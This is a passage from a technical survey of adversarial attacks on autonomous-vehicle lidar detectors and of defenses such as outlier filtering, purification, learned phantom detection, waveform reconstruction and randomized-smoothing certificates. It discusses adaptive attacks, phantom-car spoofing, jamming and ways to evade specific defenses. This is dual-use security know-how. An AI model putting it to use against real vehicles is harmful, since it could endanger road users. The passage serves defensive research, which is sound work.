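An ordinary PGD attack that shifted each coordinate by at most 0.01 was nearly as effective, reducing DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4 percent. The paper attributes this to PU-Net's sensitivity to small shifts. Such shifts also create few outliers, so the filter has little to delete.

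*Efficient Joint Gradient Based Attack Against SOR Defense* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes another attack on this filter, which computes gradients using a linear approximation of the filter. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) reports that this attack had high success rates even against DUP-Net. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) compares ten attacks on classifiers protected by outlier removal. All ten succeeded in 89 to 99 percent of attempts, on both computer-designed and scanned objects.

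### Transforming a street scan

Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested seven ways of changing a scan on their eight street-scene detectors:

- **Flipping, rotating and scaling.** The defender mirrors the scan, turns it by 22.5 degrees or enlarges it by 2.5 percent, and reverses the change in the output boxes.
- **Rounding.** Each coordinate becomes a whole number of centimetres.
- **Added noise.** Each point shifts at random, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre.
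- **Random subsampling.** The defender keeps a random 95 percent of the points.
- **Clustering-based denoising.** The defender divides the scan into 20 clusters and deletes points more than three standard deviations from their cluster's centre. Unlike statistical outlier removal, this doesn't measure how close a point is to its neighbours.

The table shows the average percentage of clean mAP that the eight detectors kept. The attacks moved points by up to 10 centimetres, removed 2 percent of them, or added 164 points. Zhang, Hou and Yuan ran the adaptive attack only by moving points.

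| Defense | Moved, unaware attack | Moved, adaptive attack | Removed, unaware attack | Added, unaware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | – | 62.3 | 81.9 |
| Flipping | 57.4 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 86.3 |
| Rotating | 59.9 | 47.8 | 63.0 | 86.4 |
| Scaling | 54.1 | 47.5 | 63.3 | 87.6 |
| Rounding | 48.0 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
| Added noise | 48.5 | 45.9 | 62.2 | 84.6 |
| Random subsampling | 51.7 | 47.5 | 62.0 | 85.1 |
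| Clustering-based denoising | 47.8 | 44.2 | 60.8 | 83.6 |

Much of the improvement against moved points came from PointPillars. It kept 59.5 percent of its mAP with rotation, 52.1 with scaling and 41.7 with flipping, but at most 14.1 with any of the other changes. This is probably because the attack exploits the offsets PointPillars computes within each pillar. Rotation and scaling both move points into different pillars, which changes the offsets. With scaling, a point 40 metres away moves by a metre, or about six pillars. Rounding changes a coordinate by at most half a centimetre, which can't undo a shift of 10 centimetres.

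The two point-based detectors gained less. Flipping raised 3DSSD from 19.1 to 33.0 percent and PointRCNN from 14.4 to 28.2 percent, so both still lost most of their accuracy even though the attacker did not know about the defense.

No transformation did much against removed points, which is unsurprising because none of them restores points. Clustering-based denoising was the least effective transformation against added points. The attack placed its points within 30 centimetres of real ones. If 20 clusters cover a whole street, each is probably many metres across, so a false point next to a car is no further from the cluster's centre than the car is.

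### When the attacker knows the transformation

An unaware attacker computes the shifts on the original scan, and the defender's transformation then disturbs them. In the adaptive attack, Zhang, Hou and Yuan computed the shifts on the transformed scan instead. For a rotation, the gradients on the two scans are related by

gradient for P = Rᵀ × gradient for RP

where P is the original scan, R is the rotation and Rᵀ is the same rotation backwards. The attacker rotates the scan, finds the most damaging shifts and turns them back by 22.5 degrees. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the shifts stay within the limit of 10 centimetres.

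Added noise is different because the attacker can't know the random values in advance. The attack therefore tries many random draws and averages the directions they give:

g = average over draws n of [ ∇L(P + n) / ‖∇L(P + n)‖ ]

Here L is the detector's loss, ∇L is its gradient, and dividing by the gradient's length gives every draw equal weight. Directions that raise the loss for only one draw tend to cancel out, leaving those that raise it regardless of the noise. This method is called expectation over transformation. Against it, the detectors kept 45.9 percent of their mAP on average, slightly less than with no defense.

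None of the other transformations helped noticeably either. The averages for voxel detectors are less informative because direct attacks on them are weak anyway, as the attacks borrowed from other networks showed. PointPillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN are a better test, and none of them kept more than 20 percent of its mAP with any transformation.

Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested only a fixed angle, but a defender could choose a new random one for every scan. An attacker could respond by averaging over angles, as with noise, but might need larger shifts to succeed at all of them. The result for random subsampling is also less certain, because Zhang, Hou and Yuan describe averaging only for noise. If their attack used the same 95 percent of points as the defense, it relied on information that a real attacker would lack. A single random sample is a weak defense either way, but a vote over many small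 samples can support a certificate.

Some attackers don't need gradients. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) confirmed on three lidar detectors that 60 false points close ahead are usually enough for an attack to succeed, without optimization against the detector. Rotating or mirroring the scan should do little against a phantom copied from a real car, since the phantom keeps its car shape. The phantoms in ATLAS had been turned by up to 11 degrees, and detectors registered many of them.

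### What a filter deletes from a street

Points are spread fairly evenly over the surfaces of ModelNet40 objects, but in a street scan they get further apart with distance. On a lidar with 2,651 horizontal steps, neighbouring rays are 2.4 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 12 centimetres apart at 50 metres. Statistical outlier removal applies one threshold to the whole scan, so it is more likely to delete distant points than near ones, even when they are real.

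The best measurements come from research on snow. In *DSOR*, Kurup and Bos (2021) ran the filter on 100 scans from a 64-beam lidar in heavy snowfall. It left most of the snow, which is densest near the sensor, and deleted parts of the surroundings. They then multiplied the threshold by each point's distance from the sensor, which made the filter delete more points within 20 metres, where most of the snow was, and fewer beyond. The new filter removed 95.6 percent of the snow, but about 35 percent of the points it deleted weren't snow. Treetops, poles and power lines beyond 20 metres disappeared, since thin objects may return only a few points.

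Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *IDSOR*, found a similar problem at a railway crossing with simulated rain. The distance-adjusted filter kept a vehicle and three pedestrians but erased the signal towers. Their own filter also uses intensity. Because rain and snow reflect weakly, it is less likely to delete bright points. On a snowy road scan, 91 percent of the points it deleted were snow, compared with 83 percent for the earlier filter. However, favoring bright points could help a spoofer, because a false pulse usually has to be brighter than the real reflection to replace it.

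A distant object can return as few as one point. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) points out that filters based on neighbouring points discard such returns and so shorten the sensor's range, which matters most at high speed.

When Xiao and colleagues applied statistical outlier removal to clean KITTI scans, three detectors lost little average precision on cars. With k set to 2, it fell from 72.3 to 71.2 for PointPillars, from 75.1 to 74.5 for PointRCNN and from 73.3 to 72.5 for PV-RCNN. These scores combine all distances, so they could hide a larger loss among distant cars. Pedestrian detection would probably suffer more, because pedestrians return roughly a quarter to half as many points as cars at the same distance, but neither these scores nor the snow tests measure how many pedestrians a detector would miss.

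The filter also takes time. Kurup and Bos found that it took 372 milliseconds to process a scan of 200,000 points on a laptop processor, while a lidar turning ten times a second produces a new scan every 100 milliseconds. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the filter raised the total processing time per scan from 60 to 114 milliseconds.

### Why a phantom car isn't an outlier

A rough calculation shows why one threshold can't separate phantoms from pedestrians. The back of a car measures about 2 by 1.5 metres. If an attacker spreads 200 points evenly over that area, they are about 12 centimetres apart. A pedestrian 45 to 50 metres away returns 16 points on average in KITTI, and on a body 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, they are about 23 centimetres apart. Any threshold low enough to delete the phantom would delete the pedestrian first. (Real lidar points are closer together within a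 row than between rows, so the exact distances would differ.)

Scaling the threshold with distance could solve this particular problem. The phantom's points, at 7 metres, are 1.7 centimetres apart per metre of distance, compared with 0.5 for the pedestrian's. But, as with *Shadow-Catcher*, the difference disappears once an attacker can match the lidar's point density.

Xiao and colleagues tested ordinary outlier removal against phantom cars of up to 200 points, placed 5 to 10 metres ahead. They report in their abstract that their own learned defense eliminated at least 70 percent of the phantoms in most cases, while the best earlier defense eliminated fewer than 30 percent with a similar loss of accuracy. In their detailed results, however, outlier removal did slightly better than the learned defense in some cases, and they note that it worked better with PointPillars than with other detectors.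 The figure of under 30 percent therefore doesn't apply to every combination of attack and detector.

When the attacker copied points from partly hidden cars and moved them closer, the filter raised PointRCNN's average precision from 67.9 to 72.6. The copied points can keep the wide spacing of a more distant car, which would make them easier to filter out. When the attacker instead optimized the points against the detector, the filter lowered average precision slightly, from 66.0 to 65.4.

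The same study also tested random sampling, but the setting was probably too mild to be informative. The study lists it as 500 points. This must mean 500 points deleted, as in the DUP-Net tests, because no detector could stay accurate on a street scan with only 500 points left. Deleting 500 of 100,000 points at random would remove about one point from a 200-point phantom.

If the attacker removes points instead, a filter can make the attack more effective. A pedestrian 20 to 25 metres away usually has 62 points, and jamming that erases 95 percent of them leaves about three. Those three are likely to be far apart, so the filter may delete them too.

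## Can a learned model pick out the attacker's points?

Outlier filters use only the spacing between points, so they delete distant pedestrians and keep phantom cars. A network trained on ordinary scans can also use shape. One such network recovered 88 to 95 percent of the cars that attackers had hidden with planted objects, and another deleted at least 70 percent of phantom cars in most tests. Only the second has been tested against an attack designed to defeat it, and the phantoms used had at most 200 points. A phantom copied from a real car at the right distance would have far fewer features that any network could use to detect it.

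### Adding noise and taking it away

A generative model is a network that has learned to produce new examples resembling its training data. A defender can use one for purification, which means making the incoming scan more like a clean scan before the detector runs on it.

Much of this work uses diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to clean point clouds in many small steps and teach a network to reverse the steps. *PointDP* (2022) uses a diffusion model to defend classifiers of single objects. It adds noise to the incoming point cloud to mask the attacker's changes, removes the noise with the network, and classifies the result. DiffPure, described in the survey *Diffusion Models* (2022), does the same for images.

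The amount of noise matters a great deal. After the first stage, a point lies at

x + δ + σn

where x is its true position, δ is the attacker's shift, n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the noise level. Suppose the attacker may have shifted a point by 10 centimetres. If σ is 5 centimetres, the best possible guess at whether the point was shifted is right 84 percent of the time, so much of the attack survives. If σ is 50 centimetres, the guess is right only 54 percent of the time, but noise that strong also scatters a pedestrian half a metre wide beyond recognition. Attackers shift many points at once, too. With 100 shifted points to compare, the best guess is back at 84 percent, even with the stronger noise.

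PointDP uses a fixed number of noise steps, while *Ada3Diff* (2022) adjusts the amount of noise to how distorted the point cloud is. *NADD* (2026) argues for more noise because it misleads white-box attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model, but warns that increasing it blindly destroys meaningful features. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced adaptive attacks that did much more damage than earlier ones, and found that a moderate number of steps gave the most robustness.

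This approach suits attacks that shift points only slightly. A phantom car is 4 metres long, so noise weak enough to preserve a pedestrian's shape would also leave the car's outline intact. The network has learned that streets contain cars and would probably restore the phantom as a car. Computing time is another obstacle. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, cite diffusion defenses for lidar detectors but consider them too computationally demanding for the computers in cars.

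### Finding the car among planted objects

The network that Zhang, Liu and colleagues built against planted objects avoids most of this cost by working on one cluster of points at a time:

1. The defense removes the road surface from the scan, groups the remaining points ahead into clusters and picks the one most like a car. If the detector reported no vehicle there, the cluster is suspicious.
2. The network estimates the surface of the car that may be hidden in the cluster. It outputs 512 surface points if the cluster has more than 256 points, and 128 if it has fewer, because a detailed estimate from sparse data tends to include points outside the car.
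3. The defense deletes every point in the cluster that lies too far from the estimated surface, and the detector searches the cleaned scan.

The estimated surface only serves as a reference for deleting points, so it can be rough and the network small. Training adjusts the network and the distance threshold in turn, to minimize

L = L_c + αL_p + βL_d

L_c measures how well the threshold separates planted points from car points, L_p measures the distance between the estimated and the true surface, and L_d measures the difference in their curvature. α and β are weights. A hard threshold would block gradients, so L_c uses a smooth curve instead, 1 / (1 + e^(−μ(d − T))), where d is a point's squared distance from the surface, T is the threshold and μ sets the steepness. The best threshold was 0.08, which corresponds to a distance of 28 centimetres if the coordinates are in metres.

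Each scan took about 0.056 seconds, including detection with PIXOR. The group's 2024 defense, which used trial and error to find the points to delete, took 2.1 to 3.2 seconds and found 75 to 88 percent of the hidden cars. A third method, which looks for the empty space an obstacle leaves behind it, found 83 percent but took over 17 seconds. The new defense took 0.09 seconds with PointPillars and 0.12 with PIXOR on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a car. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call both real-time, but the PIXOR version would fall behind a lidar turning ten times a second.

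The defense also worked on real streets, with a VLP-32c lidar on the roof of the approaching car and cardboard or an exercise ball as the planted object. It detected a parked sedan in 87 to 93 percent of attacked scans and a van in 80 percent. When both cars were moving, it detected the target in 88 to 91 percent, with the target driving at 25 or 40 km/h. In simulation, the rate fell only to 87 percent when the objects were placed between the two cars, where they blocked part of the view.

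Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't report mAP on clean scans. Any drop is probably small, because the defense changes a scan only where the detector has missed something car-like. But it can turn a harmless object into a phantom detection. In simulated streets, this happened in 2.1 percent of scans with a bus shelter, 1.3 percent with a billboard, 1.1 percent with a traffic barricade and none with a traffic drum.

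The defense only examines clusters where the detector reports no vehicle, so it is useless against phantoms. It also can't catch jamming that erases a car, because no cluster is left to examine. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the defense. Such an attacker might keep the planted points within 28 centimetres of the car's surface, or arrange the objects so that the clustering step splits the car in two. It is unclear whether objects placed this way would still hide the car.

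### Checking a detected car piece by piece

Xiao and colleagues designed their defense, the local objectness predictor, to counter phantoms. It deletes boxes from the detector's output and leaves the scan unchanged.

The predictor divides the scene into columns 1 metre square. For each column, a small network receives up to 1,024 points, each with its coordinates, intensity, offset from the column's centre and distance from the sensor. Xiao and colleagues trained the network on ordinary KITTI scans to predict whether a column overlaps a real object's box, so training needs no examples of attacks. When the detector reports an object, the defense checks the network's prediction for every column that the reported box touches. It deletes the box if half or fewer of those columns are predicted to overlap a real object's box, or 60 percent or fewer in a stricter setting.

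The main clue is that the phantom has too few points for its distance. The attacker may add at most 200 points and has to put the phantom 5 to 10 metres ahead, where an average KITTI car returns about 2,000. A fixed rule based on point count would also reject real cars that are close but half hidden, so Xiao and colleagues let the network learn from data how point density varies with distance.

They also argue that attacks optimize the phantom as a whole and neglect its parts. They compared 1,000 forged cars with a real one, and in 87 percent of cases, the less car-like half of the forged car's parts differed more from the real car than the whole forged car did. This is weak evidence, because part of a real car would also differ more from a complete car than another complete car would, and they didn't repeat the comparison with real cars in place of the forged ones.

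On clean scans, the predictor raised average precision on cars by 0.3 to 1.7 points, presumably by removing some of the detectors' ordinary mistakes. The first version took 1.3 to 1.6 seconds per scan, compared with 0.06 seconds for detection alone. Checking only the columns under detected boxes cut the extra time to 9 milliseconds in Baidu's Apollo software. In simulated drives with Apollo, the share of successful phantoms fell from 54 percent to zero, and sudden stops fell from 2 in 15 drives to none.

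Xiao and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to the predictor. The adaptive attack optimized the false points to raise both the detector's confidence and the predictor's scores. The ranges cover two network designs and both settings for deleting boxes.

| Detector | Attack success without the predictor | With the predictor | Share of phantoms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 45–46% | 13–22% | 51–72% |
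| PointRCNN | 9% | 3–5% | 41–62% |
| PV-RCNN | 13% | 6–7% | 47–56% |

The predictor therefore removed about half of these phantoms, fewer than the 70 percent it usually removed when the attack didn't account for it. Even half may overstate how well the predictor works, because an attack that fools an undefended PointRCNN only 9 percent of the time is a weak test of any defense. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the attack struggled because its two goals conflict.

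They did not adapt their other main attack, which copies the points of partly hidden real cars and moves them closer, because it involves no optimization. But an attacker with access to the predictor could easily adapt it by scoring a large collection of recorded cars and replaying the ones that pass.

### Smoothing distances and shifting points back

Two other purifiers are small and fast, but neither protects a detector. Gkillas and colleagues protect a segmentation network. Its input is a range image, which is the front view of the scan with a distance in each pixel. The attack changes the distances within a set limit, which moves points along their rays. The purifier looks for the image Y that minimizes

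½‖Y_attacked − Y‖² + λR(Y) + μ‖∇Y‖²

The first term keeps Y close to the measured image. R is a learned penalty for images that don't look clean, and the last term penalizes jumps between neighbouring pixels. λ and μ are weights. The purifier approximates the solution by alternating five times between a small step that reduces the first and last terms and a pass through a small denoising network. The purifier has a reported 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in the segmentation network and 5 million in a rival generative defense.

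Accuracy is the IoU over points, averaged across classes. On SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point, the attacks lowered it from 64.7 percent to between 41.7 and 50.1. Purification raised it to between 57.5 and 60.9, recovering 69 to 74 percent of the loss. On the SemanticPOSS dataset, purification recovered 57 to 59 percent. Purification did better overall than adversarial training, but not for cars. At the middle attack strength on SemanticPOSS, the attack lowered the IoU for cars from 78.7 to 41.7. Purification raised it to 54.7, and adversarial training raised it to 67.1.

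Gkillas and colleagues also ran the purifier on a test vehicle with a 16-beam lidar. They had no labels for these scans, so they treated the network's output on clean scans as correct, which makes the clean score 100 by definition. Purification raised the score from 43.7 to 54.1 under the weakest attack and from 32.5 to 40.1 under the strongest, recovering only 18 and 11 percent of the loss. They describe the system as real-time but report its parameter count instead of its processing time. They also don't report its effect on clean scans.

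Penalizing jumps in range can undo jitter along the rays, but it should do little against a phantom car, because the phantom's surface is as smooth as a real car's.

The other purifier, Adversarial Point Counterattack (*APC*, Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is for classifiers of single objects. After statistical outlier removal, a network computes a corrective shift for each point from its nearest neighbours and a summary of the whole object. The network was trained on pairs of clean objects and their attacked versions. The loss penalises wrong labels, distance between the corrected and clean points, and differences between the features the classifier computes for each.

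The new purifier was tested on ModelNet40 against eleven attacks. PointNet's average accuracy under attack was 6.0 percent without a defense, 65.8 with outlier removal alone, 72.3 with DUP-Net and 84.7 with the purifier. The next-best defense, IF-Defense, reached 80.6 percent but took 3.2 seconds per object, compared with 0.002 for the purifier. The purifier reduced accuracy on clean objects only from 87.6 to 86.6 percent.

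The results depended heavily on the attacks used in training. When Jung and colleagues trained the purifier on one kind of attack, average accuracy was 86.2 percent against that kind and 74.8 percent against the others, so they trained the final version on three kinds. The results also depended on the classifier. A purifier trained with the classifier DGCNN gave PointNet an average accuracy of 77.2 percent, lower than with IF-Defense.

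These attackers knew everything about the classifier but computed their attacks as if the purifier weren't there. An adaptive attack reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to zero. Jung and colleagues' purifier may be easier to attack because it adds a network's output to the input, so gradients pass straight through it. The attacker can get past the outlier filter the same way as with DUP-Net.

On a street, shifting points slightly can't restore an erased pedestrian. To remove a phantom car, the purifier would have to move hundreds of points many metres, back to whatever surface the real rays hit.

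### Going back to the waveform

A simple test could flag the area affected by jamming, because images from Yoshida and colleagues show that almost no jammed point has a neighbour within 5 centimetres. Their claim that the attack's points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone is therefore too strong. But the point cloud no longer contains the true distances, so deleting the false points only leaves a hole. The outlier filters that Yoshida and colleagues tried removed some of the noise but recovered no objects.

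The true reflection is still in the waveform, usually as a weaker peak than the attacker's pulses. Many lidars fire several lasers at once and record the reflections with separate receivers, and the network PULSAR-Net uses this to find the true peak. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same moments. Real reflections arrive at different times because each laser hits a different spot. PULSAR-Net labels each moment of every waveform as background, reflection or attack. It then blanks out the moments labeled as attack, and the strongest remaining peak becomes the point.

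Public datasets don't include waveforms, so Yoshida and colleagues simulated them from KITTI and nuScenes scans. They put a smooth pulse at each recorded distance and added false pulses with random brightness and timing, about one every 100 nanoseconds. The table shows results on the nuScenes scans. A point counts as restored if it lies within half a metre of its original position along the ray.

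| Lasers fired at once | Points restored | PointPillars' mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 82.7% | 60.0 |
| 5 | 86.1% | 63.3 |
| 110 | 86.3% | 65.5 |
| Jammed, no defense | 3.4% | 0.0 |
| No attack | – | 69.9 |

With one laser at a time, the network restored two thirds of the points, but PointPillars still detected almost nothing, probably because the remaining third was scattered across the scene. Comparing receivers is therefore essential. Three commercial lidars that Yoshida and colleagues list fire 8, 16 and 32 lasers at once, which should be enough for this comparison. The reconstruction was less useful for detection on KITTI, where PV-RCNN's mAP was 57.8 with five lasers at once, compared with 74.8 without an attack.

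They also worked with a manufacturer to build a lidar that outputs its waveforms and fires 96 lasers at once, and jammed it in real scenes. Without retraining on real data, PULSAR-Net raised CenterPoint's mAP from zero to 69.4 when the sensor was stationary, slightly above the 67.1 CenterPoint scored without jamming. In driving tests at up to 30 km/h, mAP was 63.1, but there were no scans of the same drives without jamming for comparison. The recovery rates were 92 percent in stationary tests and 73 percent in driving tests, with a vehicle counted as found at an IoU of 0.4, a looser standard than KITTI's 0.7.

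PULSAR-Net processes 31.7 scans a second on a high-end graphics card. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that it may create ghost objects, which they did not count separately. They would switch it on only after another system has detected jamming. They did not test an attacker who sends different pulses to different receivers. They think this would require aiming several beams, each no more than a millimetre wide, at a moving sensor from perhaps 100 metres away.

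### When the phantom is a recording of a real car

Unlike jamming, which destroys the shapes in a scan, replaying a recording adds a realistic shape. If an attacker replays a real car at its original distance, with the right number of points and everything behind it hidden, the result is a scan that the sensor could have recorded on a street with a car on it. A purifier that leaves every clean scan unchanged must therefore leave this one unchanged too.

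The same limit applies to a network that accepts or rejects individual cars. If it rejects a fraction a of the phantoms and a fraction b of the real cars, a − b can't exceed the total variation distance between phantom and real point clusters, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Training can bring a defense closer to this limit but can't raise it, and better spoofing equipment lowers it.

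Points injected by real spoofers still differ from genuine lidar returns, because timing errors blur and shift the phantom objects, and the intensities may be wrong. The difference was much larger in the work by Xiao and colleagues, because the point density of their copied cars didn't match the cars' distance.

In ATLAS, Zhang, Panse and colleagues assume a stronger attacker who can add thousands of points per sweep, enough to form object-like structures. Running the local objectness predictor on their phantoms would show how much the predictor depends on missing points. If it relies mainly on point density, it should reject many of the easy phantoms and few of the hard ones, which have five times as many points.

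Waveforms might also help. A spoofing laser reaches every active receiver, so on a lidar that fires several lasers at once, the false points appear in groups at equal distances, as Sato and colleagues saw on the VLP-32c. But neighbouring rays that hit the flat back of a real car also return nearly equal distances, so a defense would have to compare pulse shapes to tell the two apart. PULSAR-Net, however, has learned to recognise only jamming. Sato and colleagues could arrange false points in a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, which fires its lasers one after another and so doesn't produce these groups.

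### Attacks on the defenses themselves

Of the five systems, three protect detectors, and only the local objectness predictor has faced an adaptive attack:

| Defense | Tested on | Attacks in the tests | Adaptive attack | Effect on clean inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Two detectors | Planted objects that hide cars | No | mAP not reported | 0.03–0.06 s, including detection |
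| Xiao and colleagues | Three detectors | Phantoms of up to 200 points | Yes | Average precision on cars up 0.3–1.7 points | 0.009 s extra in Apollo |
| Gkillas and colleagues | Segmentation network | Changed distances | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| Jung and colleagues | Classifiers | Points moved, added or removed | No | PointNet's accuracy down 1 point | 0.002 s per object |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Three detectors | Jamming | No | Not reported | 0.03 s |

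The testing toolkit *LiDAR-SHIELD* runs its attacks on two detectors and three segmentation networks, all undefended, so it doesn't fill the gap. Several of its developers also worked on the range-image purifier, which they cite but don't test.

The toolkit would make such a test easy, though. It queries a model through a simple web interface that returns the model's outputs and gradients, so a tester could put a purifier and a detector behind the interface as a single model. Every attack in the toolkit would then automatically take the purifier into account.

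One of its results also casts doubt on Gkillas and colleagues' tests of their purifier, which used only gradient attacks. When the attacker could change each value in the range image by at most 0.3, a white-box gradient attack lowered the segmentation network's IoU on SemanticKITTI from 64.7 to 38.3 percent. A black-box attack with the same limit, which changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that do harm, lowered it to 19.5 percent. An attacker who has the gradients can also run the black-box attack, so the gradient attack was far from the worst case.

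## What does randomized smoothing prove about a predicted box?

None of the defenses so far comes with a certificate. Randomized smoothing provides one by running a network on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and combining the outputs. This limits how much a small change to the input can shift the combined output. For single objects, the proofs cover tiny shifts of many points or large rotations of the whole object. On simulated streets, they show that some detectors still find the car ahead when it turns or moves. The proofs don't cover points that a spoofer adds or removes.

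### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee and applied it to image classifiers. For a point cloud, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the point cloud and add a random number to every coordinate of every point, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
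2. Classify each copy and output the most common label.
3. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The output can't change as long as the attacker's shifts have a combined size below R:

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09. The combined size is the square root of the sum of the squared distances that the points move.

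The proof is a worst-case argument over all classifiers that give the top label to a share p_A of the original input's noisy copies. When an attacker shifts the input by a combined distance d, the classifier that loses the most votes is the one that separates the labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share of votes for the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). If there are only two labels, the top one keeps its majority until d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is also what the radius formula gives when p_B is 1 − p_A. The proof depends on the network only through these probabilities, so it holds for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

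The guarantee holds only with high probability because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to estimate a lower limit for its probability. They set the limit so that the certificate had at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, it takes about 6,900 copies to establish a probability of at least 0.999 at this confidence level. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ.

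The certificate applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many randomized copies of the input. A real system uses a limited number of copies and gives no answer when the vote is close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the vote close, so that the system often gives no answer.

Networks trained only on clean inputs usually do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier labelled 67 percent of images correctly. For 49 percent of images, the label was correct and had a certificate at a radius of 0.5.

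### The radius on a street

Suppose σ is 25 centimetres and the top label has a probability of 0.999, which leaves at most 0.001 for the runner-up. The radius is then 0.25 × 3.09 = 0.77 metres for all displacements combined. If an attacker shifts 100 points by 10 centimetres each, the combined displacement is √(100 × 0.1²) = 1.0 metre, which exceeds the radius. In the worst case, the top label would then keep 18 percent of the votes.

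Within the radius, an attacker could move one point by 77 centimetres, the 2,000 points of a nearby car by 1.7 centimetres each, or all 100,000 points of a scan by 2.4 millimetres each. The attacks by Zhang, Hou and Yuan moved every point by up to 10 centimetres, which is an L2 distance of up to 32 metres over the whole scan. Certifying a radius that large with the same share of votes would require a σ of about 10 metres, and that much noise would make everything on the street unrecognisable.

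The weaker interference attack by Jin and colleagues shifts each point by up to about 10 centimetres, which could give an L2 norm of up to 17 metres across a VLP-16 sweep. The attack hardly affected five detectors in simulation, so a detector can be robust to changes that are far too large to certify.

Spoofing usually moves points much further. Suppose an attacker creates a phantom car from 60 false points, each replacing a real point on a wall 10 metres behind it. The combined displacement is √60 × 10 = 77 metres, a hundred times the radius.

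The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker adds a point on a ray that had returned nothing, or deletes a point, because Gaussian noise moves points but never changes their number. A noisy copy of a scan with 100,000 points can never match a noisy copy of one with 100,001, so the votes on the first scan can't be used to infer the votes on the second. Certificates for added and removed points instead use votes over subsets of the points.

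### Turning and bending single objects

Turning an object by a few degrees can move its points further in total than the radius allows. Two studies from 2022 therefore added the noise to the transformation itself. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) certified classifiers on ModelNet40 objects. For rotation about one fixed axis, it turned each copy by a random angle. Two turns about the same axis add up, as two shifts do, so the formula for R still applies, with σ and R now angles.

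Certificates against rotation about an axis can be large because the noise changes only the angle, instead of three coordinates for every point. A PointNet classifier using 64 points gave the correct label, certified for every rotation angle about the axis, on 81.3 percent of objects.

Rotations about different axes can't be combined by adding their angles, so Chu and colleagues chose a dense grid of rotations and certified each one with ordinary noise on the coordinates. If the radius around every grid rotation reaches all the rotations in between, the certificate covers the whole range. Certified accuracy was 78.5 percent for rotations of up to 5 degrees about any axis, 69.2 percent for up to 10 degrees and 55.5 percent for up to 15.

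The method also works well on larger point clouds. An earlier verifier, DeepG3D, bounds the network's calculations directly, and these bounds loosen as the number of points grows. For rotations of up to 3 degrees about a fixed axis, with 1,024 points per object, DeepG3D certified 32.3 percent of objects and *TPC* certified 90.5 percent. However, DeepG3D's certificates are certain, while those from smoothing hold with 99.9 percent confidence.

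When the attacker could shift points freely, certificates covered much less. Chu and colleagues reached 77.3 percent certified accuracy at a combined radius of 0.1, with 256 points on objects scaled to fit a ball of radius 1. For a car 4 metres long, that radius would be about 24 centimetres in total, or 1.5 centimetres for each point.

In *3DeformRS*, Pérez, Pérez and colleagues tested four classifiers, applying noise to rotations, twists and other deformations. PointNet's average certified radius for rotation about one axis was 151 degrees on ModelNet40, but only 17 degrees on ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned real objects. Training probably explains at least part of the difference, since PointNet had trained on rotated objects only for ModelNet40. With noise on every coordinate, the average radius was 0.05 to 0.10 on shapes scaled to a standard size. Pérez and colleagues consider such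 certificates useful only for imperceptible changes.

A rotation certificate covers only exact rotations, so the proof no longer holds if the attacker also moves a single point. Turning a real car also changes which sides the sensor can see, so the new lidar scan doesn't contain just the same points rotated.

### From labels to coordinates

A vote over the noisy copies works for labels but not for the coordinates of a box, which differ slightly from copy to copy. The coordinates can be averaged instead, but a few extreme values can move an average a long way. Suppose a detector can report a car anywhere from 0 to 70 metres ahead, and the average over the copies is 35 metres. If the attacker's combined shift equals σ, the guarantee for averages is only that the new average lies between 11 and 59 metres, even if every copy originally gave exactly 35.

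Chiang and colleagues used the median instead. Whether a coordinate lies below some value, such as 36 metres, is a yes-or-no question, so the guarantee for labels limits how much the share of "yes" answers can change. Applying this to every possible value gives a range for the median. If the attacker's combined shift is at most ε, the median after the attack lies between two percentiles of the coordinate before the attack:

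lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

When ε equals σ, the bounds on the median are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 16th percentile of the car's distance is 34.8 metres and the 84th is 35.3, no attack within the budget can move the median outside that range. Predictions from noisy copies that fall outside the range can be wildly wrong without changing it.

Chiang and colleagues bound each box coordinate separately and treat the label as one more coordinate, which must not vary at all. The upper and lower bounds on an image box's four coordinates form 16 combinations, and the possible box that overlaps the true box least is usually one of them. The method certifies the detection if that box has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box.

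### Matching boxes across copies

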